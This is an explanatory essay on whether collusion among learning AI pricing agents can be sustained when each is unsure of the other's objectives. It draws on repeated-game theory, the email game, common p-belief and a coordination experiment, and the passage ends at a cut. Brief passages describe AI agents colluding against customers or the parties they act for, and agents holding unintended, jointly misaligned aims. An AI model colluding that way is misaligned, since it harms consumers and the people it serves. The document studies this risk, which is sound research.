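# Does collusion among learning AI agents survive uncertainty about each other's objectives?

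## What does it mean for learning agents to collude while unsure of each other's objectives?

Collusion is coordinated behaviour that gives a group of agents more than competition would, at the expense of their customers or of the party they act for. The familiar example is a cartel, in which firms agree to keep prices high. Software now helps to set many prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped to price roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon. Some of these programs learn by trying out prices, recording the profit and adjusting. Economists and computer scientists have asked whether such programs can end up colluding without anyone planning it. The usual theory of how collusion is sustained assumes that each party knows the others' objectives, but programs run separately by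 different firms have no obvious way to find these out.

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, starts with two competitors who sell the same line of books online. Each firm's manager, unaware that the other has done the same, installs a program that experiments with pricing rules to find the most profitable one. Profits dip a little at first, but then prices rise, profits follow, and both managers keep the software. Harrington postulates that this can happen and asks what the law could do about it.

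In his story both programs maximise profit, but neither has information about the other's objective. The rival program could instead be set up to win market share, clear the warehouse by the end of the month, or avoid anything that resembles a cartel. A website shows an agent's price but not its objective, meaning whatever it is trying to maximise and how much weight it gives to the future.

The usual standard for judging whether the booksellers' prices are too high is the competitive benchmark, the price that results when each firm maximises its own profit for the current period, given what the others charge. Game theorists call this the Nash equilibrium of the game played once, meaning that no firm could gain by changing its price alone. Harrington points out that the benchmark can be above cost, because firms may have some market power without coordinating. A large margin by itself is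 therefore weak evidence of collusion. Firms are tempted to collude because they would all earn more if they raised prices together, even though each is already doing the best it can individually at the benchmark.

Firms can collude by explicit agreement, or tacitly, by observing and reacting to each other's prices. Bichler and colleagues quote an OECD definition in which competitors maintain tacit collusion "by recognizing their mutual interdependence", which implies that each firm has some view of the others.

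### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each firm can choose only between two prices. A firm cooperates with its rival, at customers' expense, by keeping its price high, and defects by undercutting. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2014) uses the following payoffs per period, with the row agent's payoff first.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
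| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agents play the game only once, each does better by defecting, getting 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, which is the competitive benchmark in this example.

Repetition matters because undercutting today can cost something tomorrow. How much it costs depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 next period counts as 90 today. Suppose that both agents follow grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating receives

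3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects at once collects 4, and then 1 in every later period, because its rival never cooperates again:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as undercutting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ ≥ 1/3. Undercutting gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later period, and the discounted loss is at least as large as the gain when the discount factor δ is at least 1/3. Waiting to undercut does not help, because the agent faces the same comparison later. Maor and Solan get the same threshold for tit-for-tat, the milder strategy of copying the other agent's last move.

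Meeting the threshold makes collusion possible but does not guarantee it. Permanent competition is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, because an agent that expects the other to defect in every period does best by defecting in every period too. There are usually many other equilibria, since sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs, a standard result about repeated games known as the folk theorem.

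### The beliefs inside the calculation

Both sums above assume, without justification, that the other agent plays grim trigger. For an agent with δ = 1/2, well above the threshold, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting is worth 5 if its rival is certain to play grim trigger. Suppose instead that the rival plays grim trigger with a probability of 40 per cent and otherwise defects in every period. Cooperating is still worth 6 against grim trigger but only 1 against constant defection (nothing in the first period, then 1 in each later period), for an expected value of 3. Defecting is worth 5 or 2, for an expected value of 3.2, so the agent does better to defect even though it is patient enough to collude.

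The 40 per cent is a belief, which in game theory means only a probability that an agent uses in making a choice. A first-order belief is about the facts themselves, such as whether the other agent has a discount factor above 1/3. A higher-order belief is about another agent's beliefs, such as what A thinks B thinks A wants. Higher-order beliefs matter because B faces the same calculation as A. If B doubts A's patience, B will undercut, and if A expects this, A will undercut as well, even when A is quite sure that B is patient. Maor and Solan find that grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if both discount factors are at least 1/3, each agent gives a high enough probability to the other's discount factor being at least 1/3, each gives a high enough probability to the other's holding that belief, and so on without end.

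Using the first move as a signal can fail to solve this problem, as Maor and Solan show. Suppose each agent cooperates in the opening period if its discount factor is at least 1/3 and defects if not, and they continue cooperating only if both cooperated in that period. A patient agent that thinks its rival is probably impatient would rather defect in the opening period than risk getting nothing, so it falsely signals impatience.

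The derivation of 1/3 required the agents' objectives to be "known" in a stronger sense than the everyday one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student knows this, but each may think that she alone knows. When one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge. According to the encyclopedia, David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of it in 1969, and Robert Aumann was among those who later defined it independently.

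The booksellers' programs have nothing like the remark in the classroom. Each firm could correctly believe that the other is patient and wants profit, and both could still hesitate, because neither knows what the other believes about it. A proof is needed to show how much of the endless chain of "knows that the other knows" collusion requires. Game theorists also have a weaker substitute for common knowledge, called common p-belief, which replaces each "knows" with "believes with probability at least p".

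### Difference, uncertainty and the absence of beliefs

Uncertainty about objectives is separate from a difference in objectives. If one agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5, and both facts are common knowledge, their objectives differ but neither agent is uncertain. Grim trigger still works because both discount factors exceed 1/3. A known difference may even expand the payoffs that agents can reach. Maor and Solan cite a 1999 result by Lehrer and Pauzner that two players with different discount factors can typically reach payoffs that the one-period game does not offer even on average. They do this by trading over time, with the impatient player taking more early on and the patient one more later. Conversely, two firms might run copies of the same program with the same instructions without knowing it. Their agents would share an objective but still be uncertain about each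 other's.

An agent can also know its rival's objective perfectly and still be unsure what the rival will do. *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, a page describing research the Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund, separates structural uncertainty, about private information that others hold, from strategic uncertainty, about how they will act. Strategic uncertainty can arise in the prisoner's dilemma above however patient the agents are, because permanent defection is always an equilibrium, whatever other equilibria exist. Doubt about objectives is therefore only one possible explanation when two agents in an experiment fail to collude, since they may instead have failed to settle on the same strategy.

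Many learning programs do not represent other agents' objectives. Q-learning, the method behind most of the simulations, estimates the long-run value of each action from experience and contains no model of the other agents. Bichler and colleagues think that pricing agents in real markets are best described by what they call bandit feedback, in which a seller posts a price, observes the profit, and often has little or no information about demand or other sellers' strategies. The agents in *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) have no information about the game or about their competitor's actions and outcomes, yet some still reach seemingly collusive results.

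Such a program assigns no probabilities to its rival's possible objectives, so it makes little sense to ask whether it can tolerate uncertainty about them. The rival's objective can still affect it through the prices the rival charges, so the useful question is whether high prices survive when the rival behaves differently, perhaps because it is maximising something else. Agents built on large language models are harder to classify. They can write down a guess about a competitor's motives when asked, but only experiments can establish whether that guess influences the prices they set.

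### What an agent may not know

Game theorists say a game has incomplete information when at least one agent does not know another's objective. An agent's type is everything it privately knows that affects its choices, including its own objective and its beliefs about the others. In a pricing market, an agent may be unsure about a rival's type in several ways.

- Its patience. A firm that is short of cash may discount next year's profits heavily, and its prices need not reveal this until the day it undercuts. Maor and Solan described the literature on unknown discount factors as "quite scant" in 2014.
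- Its costs. In the standard model a firm's profit is the quantity it sells times the difference between price and unit cost. When two firms sell identical goods at different costs, the cheaper firm typically prices at or just below the other's cost, as Bichler and colleagues explain, so the competitive benchmark itself depends on numbers that each firm keeps private. A rival that lowers its price because its supplier became cheaper looks very much like a rival that is cheating.
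- Whose interests it serves. The agent may act for the firm that runs it or for a platform that hosts it. It may also have acquired, in training, aims that nobody intended. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, extend the term AI collusion to agents whose interests complement each other but who are "jointly misaligned", so that their working together is the harm.
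- Whether it is willing to collude at all. A patient, low-cost agent that faithfully serves its owner might have instructions from the owner's lawyers never to match a competitor's price increase. In Maor and Solan's model some agents defect in every period, and these include patient ones that are too pessimistic about their rival.

Any of these can show up as a price cut. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, describes inferring other firms' motivations as far from trivial and leaves unclear how much better firms might get at it.

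### High prices and what holds them up

Prices above the competitive benchmark are a collusive outcome. In a collusive equilibrium, punishments keep prices up by making deviation unprofitable. The two often occur together, but other mechanisms can also produce high prices, so a regulator who sees only a stable high price cannot tell which mechanism is responsible.

Harrington defines collusion as firms using strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. High prices alone don't meet this definition. In his example, firms lobby the government for a price floor, which raises prices above the competitive level without any firm deterring another. He compares collusion to a contract without a court. The penalty must be severe enough to outweigh the gain from undercutting, and credible, meaning that it is in the firms' own interest to carry it out. Grim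 trigger's punishment is credible in the prisoner's dilemma because once each agent expects the other to defect forever, defecting is the best it can do.

Harrington adds that a firm can expect to profit from a collusive strategy only if it believes the others have adopted it too, and infers that colluding firms must have some mutual understanding. American courts look for a similar "meeting of minds", but they also consider how the firms reached it, and plaintiffs have almost always needed evidence of communication. Harrington concludes that collusion by programs that choose pricing rules without human intervention does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American prohibition on agreements between competitors.

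Other researchers use "collusion" more loosely. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies "algorithmic collusion" to any prices above the competitive level, but cautions that high algorithmic prices are not the same as collusion in the narrow sense. In some models, high prices arise without collusion in that sense. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two short-sighted firms independently choose and update the specification of a pricing algorithm. The model rules out both explicit and implicit collusion, yet prices can still rise to the joint-monopoly level. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), firms that use Q-learning can sustain a high price through "naive collusion", a combination of strategies that involves no punishment, so tests that look for punishment can miss it.

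I would be wrong to treat this as a quarrel over vocabulary, since the mechanism decides what uncertainty can do.

A threat deters an agent only if the agent expects it to be carried out, so doubt about a rival's patience or willingness to retaliate directly affects whether the threat works, as in the 40 per cent example. Such doubt cannot weaken high prices that rest on no threat, but those prices may be vulnerable to a rival that undercuts them and meets no retaliation. An experiment in which programs keep prices high without knowing each other's objectives therefore does not yet show that a collusive equilibrium has survived uncertainty. The experimenter would also have to force one program to cut its price, watch whether the other retaliates, and check whether the cut loses money over time.

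### Why the conditions for collusion remain unsettled

No general theory predicts which of these mechanisms will arise. Bichler and colleagues find no comprehensive account of when learning algorithms converge to the competitive equilibrium and when they produce collusion, price cycles or chaotic prices. Hammond and colleagues judged in 2025 that the vast majority of work on AI collusion was speculative or limited to simple settings.

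On its grant page *Collusion*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for general results about what makes collusion easier or harder, and lists the similarity of the agents and their objectives among the conditions to study. It is unlikely to fund work that only shows a correlation between some condition and collusion in one specific setting. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute asks the more basic question of which solution concepts, such as the various refinements of Nash equilibrium, are right for interactions between AIs. AI agents might share code or reasoning to make a commitment credible, and they might coordinate in ways that people would not expect from other people.

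In June 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners announced up to $10 million for research on how large groups of agents behave. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives as a reason that most safety evaluations analyse models in isolation. The call for proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, notes that a single actor orchestrates all the agents in most current systems, but that agents from different actors are beginning to meet on shared infrastructure. A single actor can tell its agents each other's objectives. The two booksellers would have to talk to each other to do that, and competition law discourages such contact.

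## Does collusion require common knowledge of the other agents' objectives?

The two booksellers could try to settle their doubts by having their programs message each other. Legality aside, suppose one program sends "my owner is patient, and I will raise my price on Monday" over a connection that sometimes loses messages. The second program receives the message and replies, but it cannot tell whether its reply arrived. If the reply was lost, the first program may leave its price unchanged. Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1970s and found that no number of replies removes the doubt completely. How much this matters for collusion depends on whether the agents need certainty or only good odds.

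### Coordination that must never fail

In the standard version of the problem, two generals want to attack a common enemy. They win only if both attack at the same time, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. If General A sends "attack at dawn" and the messenger gets through, A still does not know that the message arrived, so A will not attack. B can infer this, so B holds back too. If B sends an acknowledgement, B does not know whether it arrived. Yemini and Cohen proved in 1979, by induction on the number of messages, that no number of successful deliveries is enough for the generals to attack.

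Halpern and Moses (1990) traced the difficulty to common knowledge in two theorems, which *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) restates. By the first, whenever generals who follow a correct protocol attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. By the second, if messages may stop arriving at any point, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without any communication. The generals do not attack if they hear nothing, so under a correct protocol they never attack.

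Reliable delivery does not produce common knowledge if the delay is uncertain. Suppose that every message from Alice reaches Bob within a time ε, but doesn't include when she sent it. After ε has passed, Alice knows that Bob knows she sent it. The next level, in which Alice knows that Bob knows that Alice knows that Bob knows, takes another ε, and so does every level after that, so they never reach common knowledge, however small ε is. If Alice instead writes the sending time into the message and both use the same clock, the message becomes common knowledge as soon as ε has passed. The shared clock helps because everyone must reach common knowledge at the same moment, since nobody can know that a fact is common knowledge while somebody else does not. Public prices with time stamps can therefore become common knowledge, though the objectives behind them stay private.

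Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) similarly show, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, that agents need common knowledge of each other's strategies to solve the binary consensus problem, in which they must all agree on one of two values.

These theorems set a high standard for coordination, since a correct protocol for the generals must ensure that neither ever attacks alone. A bookseller who raises the price alone loses some sales but can lower it again the following week, so the risk may be worth taking. Fagin and colleagues offer two ways out of the paradox that common knowledge is both necessary and unattainable. One is to weaken the requirements for coordination, and the other is to model time more coarsely, so that nearly simultaneous events count as simultaneous. Predicting what firms would do requires taking into account the gains, losses and probabilities.

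### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) did this in *The Electronic Mail Game*, and coordination still failed. His two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. The world is in one of two states, a or b, and a is slightly more likely. *Uncommon Knowledge*, an Oxford doctoral thesis in philosophy, lists each player's payoffs as follows, where the loss L is larger than the gain M.

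| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Choose A** | M in state a, 0 in state b | 0 |
| **Choose B** | −L | 0 in state a, M in state b |

A is always safe, while B, like a price increase, benefits a player only if the conditions are right and the other player also chooses it.

Only player 1 learns the state. In state b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, and the two keep replying automatically until a message is lost. Each message has the same small chance ε of being lost. Afterwards, each player sees how many messages their own computer sent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses probabilities of 0.51 for state a and 0.49 for state b. The argument below uses those probabilities and ε = 0.1.

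1. In state a, player 1's computer sends nothing and player 1 chooses A.
2. Suppose player 2 receives nothing. Either the state is a (probability 0.51), or it is b and the first message went missing (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). Player 2 is therefore about 91 per cent sure that the state is a and that player 1 has chosen A, so player 2 chooses A as well.
3. Suppose player 1 knows that the state is b, but has had no reply. Either the message went missing (0.1), or it arrived and the reply went missing (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The first is more likely, at about 53 per cent, and in that case player 2 chooses A by step 2. Choosing B would lose L with a probability of 53 per cent and gain M with at most 47 per cent. Since L is larger than M, player 1 chooses A.
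4. Suppose player 2 has received one message, and no answer came to the reply. Player 2 is 53 per cent sure that the reply went missing, which leaves player 1 in the position of step 3, choosing A. So player 2 chooses A too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. If a player gets no reply, the probability that their own last message was lost, rather than the reply to it, is 1/(2 − ε), which is above one half however reliable the connection. After a hundred deliveries, both players know that the state is b, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on for about a hundred levels. Both still choose A in the only equilibrium in which player 1 chooses A in state a. If state b were common knowledge, both choosing B would be an equilibrium and would earn each of them M.

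The result depends on step 3, which needs L to be larger than M, or nearly so. If (1 − ε)M is greater than L, the chain of reasoning fails at its first link, because player 1 does better to choose B after sending a single message, even without a reply, provided that player 2 chooses B on receiving it.

Rubinstein showed that a known limit on the number of messages also makes coordination possible. Suppose both players are certain that there will be exactly one message and one reply. After sending the reply, player 2 has an expected payoff of (1 − ε)M − εL from choosing B, which is positive when ε is small. Player 2 does not know whether the reply arrived, so the players lack even a second level of mutual knowledge about what they will do. *Uncommon Knowledge* also cites a 2001 paper in which Binmore and Samuelson make messages voluntary and assume that attending to them reduces a player's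 payoff. Coordination after a few messages is then evolutionarily stable if the reduction is small enough, and ignoring every message is not.

In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players symmetrically, and they can coordinate on the risky, more rewarding action with at most mutual knowledge, as long as messages rarely fail. But *Faulty Communication* finds that the coordination failure in Rubinstein's email game persists with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. The failure may also persist when players choose whether to communicate.

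### From knowledge to probability

In state b, a player who thinks the other will choose B with probability q expects qM − (1 − q)L from choosing B and 0 from choosing A. B is therefore the better choice when q exceeds L/(L + M), which is more than one half when L is larger than M. In Rubinstein's chain of messages, q stays below one half for the player next to the edge of the chain. If a mediator instead messages both players, and the messages fail independently, a player who receives one can assign probability 1 − ε to the other having received theirs. Neither arrangement creates common knowledge, but only the chain leaves a player with worse than even odds that the other will choose B.

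Common p-belief, which Monderer and Samet introduced in 1989, measures this by replacing knowledge at every level of common knowledge with belief of probability at least p. In the email game, state b never becomes common ½-belief, however many messages get through. With the mediator, it becomes common (1 − ε)-belief whenever both messages arrive.

The definition still contains an infinite list, which no firm could check item by item. Maor and Solan give an equivalent condition, adapted from Monderer and Samet, that needs only two checks. A fact is common p-belief if some event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, every agent believes with probability at least p (1) that the fact is true and (2) that the event has occurred.

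For example, suppose a trade newsletter reliably reports that both booksellers are patient, and each bookseller who reads an issue is 95 per cent sure the other has read it. When both have read it, both believe the report, and each is 95 per cent sure that both have read it. Each is therefore 95 per cent sure that both believe the report, and 95 per cent sure that the other is 95 per cent sure of this, and so on. The probability stays at 95 per cent at every level instead of shrinking, because every level relies on the same event, that both have read the issue. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. A remark made aloud in a classroom is the limiting case, with p equal to 1.

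### How confident a colluding agent must be

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the email game, each agent can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. With the payoffs from the previous section, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In Maor and Solan's model, each agent knows its own discount factor δ but is unsure of its partner's. Each either plays grim trigger or defects in every period.

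Let q be the probability that an agent gives to its partner's playing grim trigger. If the partner does, the sums in the previous section show that cooperating gains

3/(1 − δ) − 4 − δ/(1 − δ) = (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ).

If the partner defects in every period, the cooperator gets 0 instead of 1 in the first period and the same as a defector afterwards, a loss of exactly 1. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

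q(3δ − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − q.

Collecting the terms in q gives 2δq/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so

q ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

At δ = 1/3 the agent must be certain that its partner is not hostile, and below 1/3 the required probability exceeds 1, so the agent never cooperates. At δ = 0.9 the required probability is under 6 per cent. A very patient agent can therefore expect to gain from trying to cooperate even with a partner it considers probably hostile, because a failed attempt lowers its payoff by 1 only once, while a successful one brings 2 more than defection in every later period.

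Because the required probability depends on the agent's own patience, no single p applies to every agent. Maor and Solan therefore extend common p-belief to common f-belief, in which the probability each agent requires is a function f of its private information. They prove that a division of types into cooperators and defectors is an equilibrium if and only if three conditions hold. First, every cooperator has a discount factor δ of at least 1/3. Second, every cooperator assigns a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2δ) to its partner cooperating. Third, every defector assigns a probability of at most (1 − δ)/(2δ), using its own δ, to its partner cooperating, since otherwise it would prefer to cooperate.

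To find the largest group of types that can cooperate, we start with every type that is patient enough and remove those that are not confident enough that their partner belongs to the group. Each round of removals makes the remaining types less confident, so we repeat the check until a round removes nobody. The types that remain are a fixed point. Cooperation is possible if there are any, so we don't have to work through the endless beliefs about beliefs one level at a time.

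### Two markets with three types of firm

Suppose that each firm's discount factor is drawn independently and is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. Both firms know the probability of each value, but each sees only its own draw. The first market below comes from Maor and Solan, and the second changes only the probabilities.

| Discount factor | Probability of cooperation it requires | Chance in first market | Chance in second market |
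| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 3/2 (never cooperates) | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| 3/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.1 |

In the first market, a firm has a 2/3 chance of facing one of the two patient types. That exceeds both 1/2 and 1/6, so both patient types can cooperate. Two firms drawn at random then collude with probability 4/9, although neither has learned the other's objective before the first price.

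In the second market, the chance of facing a patient type is 0.4. The most patient type needs only 1/6 to cooperate, but the middle type needs 0.5 and drops out. That leaves only the most patient firms, those with a discount factor of 3/4, and the chance of facing one is 0.1. Because this is below 1/6, they drop out as well and nobody cooperates. If two of the most patient firms meet, they compete forever and earn 1 each per period, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. The most patient type would have cooperated despite the chance of facing an impatient firm if the middle type had also been willing to.

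The collapse can be abrupt. If a tenth of the probability moves from the impatient type to the middle one, making the chances 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the middle type has exactly the 0.5 it requires, and both patient types can cooperate again. A regulator who knew only how many very patient firms were in the market could not tell these two cases apart.

Even when the conditions hold, firms may not collude. The first market has a second equilibrium in which only the most patient type cooperates. Each firm of that type sees a 1/3 chance that the other will cooperate, which is above the 1/6 it needs to cooperate itself but below the 1/2 that the middle type would need. In a third equilibrium, no type cooperates. Maor and Solan note that the players could communicate before the game, or use a mediator, to agree on the equilibrium with the most cooperation. Sellers who did this would be close to an ordinary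 cartel.

### Knowing the objective almost exactly

Maor and Solan show that firms using grim trigger can find it much harder to collude without common knowledge of each other's discount factors, even if their estimates are very precise. Under common knowledge, any two firms with discount factors above 1/3 can cooperate. If each firm instead believes that the other's discount factor lies within a tiny distance of its own, with equal chances above and below, the cutoff rises to 1/2, however small that distance is.

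This is because a firm exactly at the cutoff thinks there is an even chance that its partner is above the cutoff and will cooperate. A firm with a discount factor just over 1/3 needs to be nearly certain that its partner will cooperate, so it doesn't cooperate itself. That raises the cutoff, and the firm at the new cutoff faces the same even chance. The cutoff stops rising at 1/2, where an even chance is enough for a firm to cooperate.

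Two firms with discount factors of 0.45, each of which knows the other's to within 0.001, cannot sustain cooperation with grim trigger. This is true even though both know that both factors are above 1/3, both know that the other knows it, and so on for more than a hundred levels. A very small uncertainty at the 1/3 threshold prevents cooperation even between firms well above it, much as uncertainty about whether the last message arrived prevents coordination in the email game.

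High common p-belief sustains cooperation better than high precision does. Maor and Solan find that grim trigger sustains nearly as much cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as it does under common knowledge, provided the discount factors are very likely to be common p-belief with p close to 1. The outcome is only an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

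That result does not hold in general for games with more than two actions, which is a serious limitation because real sellers can choose among many prices. In one of Maor and Solan's examples, a third action yields 6 against a cooperator but nothing against a defector, and discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The temptation of 6 raises the patience needed for cooperation to 3/5, so 40 per cent of firms could cooperate, and they would be confident enough to do so. But the impatient firms would no longer choose ordinary defection, because against a 40 per cent chance of a cooperator it yields 2.2 in the first period, while the third action yields 2.4. The only equilibrium division into grim-trigger cooperators and ordinary defectors is then the one in which nobody cooperates.

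### Paying for a signal

These limits apply to firms that must decide in the first period whether to play grim trigger. A firm might instead use that period to reveal its type. This can fail when both firms signal at once, as the previous section described, but it can work when only one firm has something to reveal.

In Maor and Solan's example, it is common knowledge that the first firm has a discount factor of 1/2. The second firm is either patient, with a discount factor of 1/2, or impatient, with 1/4, and the probability that it is patient is below 1/2. The first firm will cooperate only if that probability is at least 1/2, so grim trigger from the start cannot sustain collusion. Suppose instead that the first firm defects in the opening period, while the second cooperates if it is patient and defects if it is impatient. If the second firm cooperated, both play grim trigger from the second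 period on, ignoring the first firm's opening defection. Otherwise, both defect forever.

The patient second firm gets nothing in the opening period and 3 in every later one, which is worth 3 in total at a discount factor of 1/2. Defecting would give it 1 in every period, worth 2. An impatient second firm, with a discount factor of 1/4, gets a total of 4/3 from defecting throughout. (Maor and Solan print 2 instead of 4/3, but the conclusion is the same.) If it imitated the patient type and then defected in the second period, it would get 0, then 4, then 1 in every later period. This is worth only 13/12, so it does better by defecting from the start.

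The same comparison for any discount factor shows that the signal separates patient from impatient firms at exactly 1/3. A firm with a discount factor above 1/3 gains by paying for the signal and then keeping to the bargain, while a firm below 1/3 does better not to send it. A seller could send this kind of signal by raising its price for a week, knowing that its rival would not follow until the next. Initial doubt about patience can therefore delay collusion without preventing it, even where that doubt would prevent collusion under plain grim trigger.

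### Whether common knowledge explains coordination

Another objection is that people routinely coordinate over unreliable channels. Some philosophers and social scientists infer that these people must have common knowledge, because it would explain their success. *Uncommon Knowledge* argues that other explanations are better. If two generals exchanged seventeen messages and then stayed in camp because they thought seventeen was not enough, their king would consider the excuse unreasonable.

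The thesis also distinguishes common knowledge from what a general needs in order to act, which is a sufficiently confident belief about what the other general will do. Common knowledge helps only so far as it supplies that belief. Suppose an angel visits each general privately and truthfully says that the other will attack. Each now has good reason to attack, although neither knows what the other knows. The angel could even have told each of them that the other had gone mad and would attack without thinking. Conversely, a public announcement that one general had received a message would not help if neither could tell what the other would do about it.

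Halpern and Moses prove that coordinated attack requires common knowledge, but according to the thesis, their proof relies on common belief that is built into the model. Models of this kind assume that each general attacks only if he believes the other will, and whatever holds everywhere in such a model is automatically common belief among its agents. If the generals may lack common belief in that rule, there are models in which both attack without common belief that they are attacking, even though they mutually believe in the rule to any chosen finite depth.

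As an alternative, the thesis proposes that people reason only to a limited depth. The simplest type of player acts after receiving a certain number of messages. The next type estimates how many people act after each number of messages, and acts if the odds are good enough. Higher types consider the reasoning of the types below them, but no one does this indefinitely. The author considers it plausible that most people would expect others to act after four or five messages. The proposal fits the email game experiments cited in the thesis, in which people do coordinate, though less often than when they have public information.

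In a further example, called Sapling, two game show contestants see a tree 5 feet 10 inches tall. If it is taller than 6 inches and both press a button, they win $1,000,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the tree is too short, pays $10,000. They cannot talk, but each can judge the tree's height to within 6 inches and the other's estimate to within 1 inch. One contestant knows that the tree is at least 5 feet 4 inches tall, and knows that the other knows that it is at least 5 feet 3. Each further level lowers this minimum by an inch, and after about sixty levels it is no longer above 6 inches. It is therefore not common knowledge that the tree is tall enough, though anyone can see that it is. According to the thesis, the contestants would clearly press.

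This thought experiment relies on assumptions about how people judge heights, which readers may reject. If the assumptions hold, it counts against common knowledge but not against common p-belief. Pressing is worthwhile at odds of only about 1 in 100, because the prize is a hundred times the penalty. Even a contestant whose estimate is right at a cutoff would think the other's estimate has about an even chance of being above it. In the email game, an almost even chance was not enough, because the possible loss was larger than the possible gain. The gaps in knowledge are similar in the two examples, but the different stakes lead to opposite results.

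### The canteen experiment

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested how 680 participants recruited online and 122 students at the Technical University of Denmark handled such gaps. In their game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best to meet in the canteen. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office. Each participant chose the canteen or the office, then rated how certain they were that their colleague had made the same choice.

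The online participants started with a bonus of $10 and played up to ten rounds. In each round, a participant who was fully certain lost about a cent if both chose the canteen, about two cents if both chose the office and $9.21 if they chose differently. Someone who arrives at 8:50 must allow for a colleague who arrives at 9:00 and goes to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 must allow for a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and faces the same uncertainty, and so on back to the earliest bus. A pair can rule out a mismatch only if both choose the office every time, which would have left each of them with $9.80.

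The participants did not play this way. Their average bonus was $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 online pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. Participants chose the canteen about 90 per cent of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. Almost half the pairs that included someone arriving at 8:50 failed to coordinate. Participants did not learn to choose the office in later rounds, although the students played up to thirty. Bolander and colleagues asked afterwards what arrival time would make the canteen safe if the pair could agree on one beforehand, and fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that no such time exists. Asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89 per cent said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, though some of them may have meant the phrase in its everyday sense.

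Bolander and colleagues conclude that people mistake a few levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge. Despite the losses, the canteen was the better choice for someone who arrived at 8:40, because given how others behaved, they had roughly a three in four chance of finding their colleague there. Avoiding the losses around 8:50 would have required both members of a pair to change their habits.

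The experiment is a better guide to how deeply people reason than to whether they would collude. A participant who went to the office alone lost as much as the colleague left in the canteen, whereas a firm that undercuts alone gets the highest payoff in the game. People who coordinate after only shallow reasoning about each other's beliefs might therefore be less willing to do so when a partner can profit from betraying them. Language models may also reason to different depths than people do.

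### What the agents must believe

Collusion does not require common knowledge of objectives. If agents choose by weighing probabilities, each must be confident enough that the other will cooperate and will punish undercutting. How confident it must be depends on the stakes and its own patience. Knowing the other agent's objective helps predict what that agent will do, but a record of its past prices could justify the same confidence without showing why it charged them.

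Some beliefs about beliefs still matter, because each agent's behaviour depends on what it expects of the other. In the second market, two firms that were both patient enough to collude failed to do so because each might have been facing a rival that was not patient enough. A public event that makes both firms' patience common p-belief, with p high enough, would allow them to cooperate. If only one firm's patience is in doubt, a costly opening move would also allow cooperation. Neither would guarantee it, since competing forever remains an equilibrium.

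## Can a very small doubt about the other agent's payoffs make collusion unravel?

Firms that know each other's discount factors almost exactly can still fail to collude with grim trigger, as Maor and Solan showed. Their result covers only grim trigger and doubts about patience. A bookseller may instead be sure of its rival's objective in ordinary weeks, but suspect that the rival will occasionally need cash so badly that it will undercut whatever the consequences. Game theorists study such doubts by adding a little uncertainty to a game whose payoffs everyone knows, then checking whether an equilibrium has a close counterpart in the new game. They call an equilibrium robust if it has one in every game that differs from the original only by a small uncertainty about payoffs.

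### What counts as a small doubt

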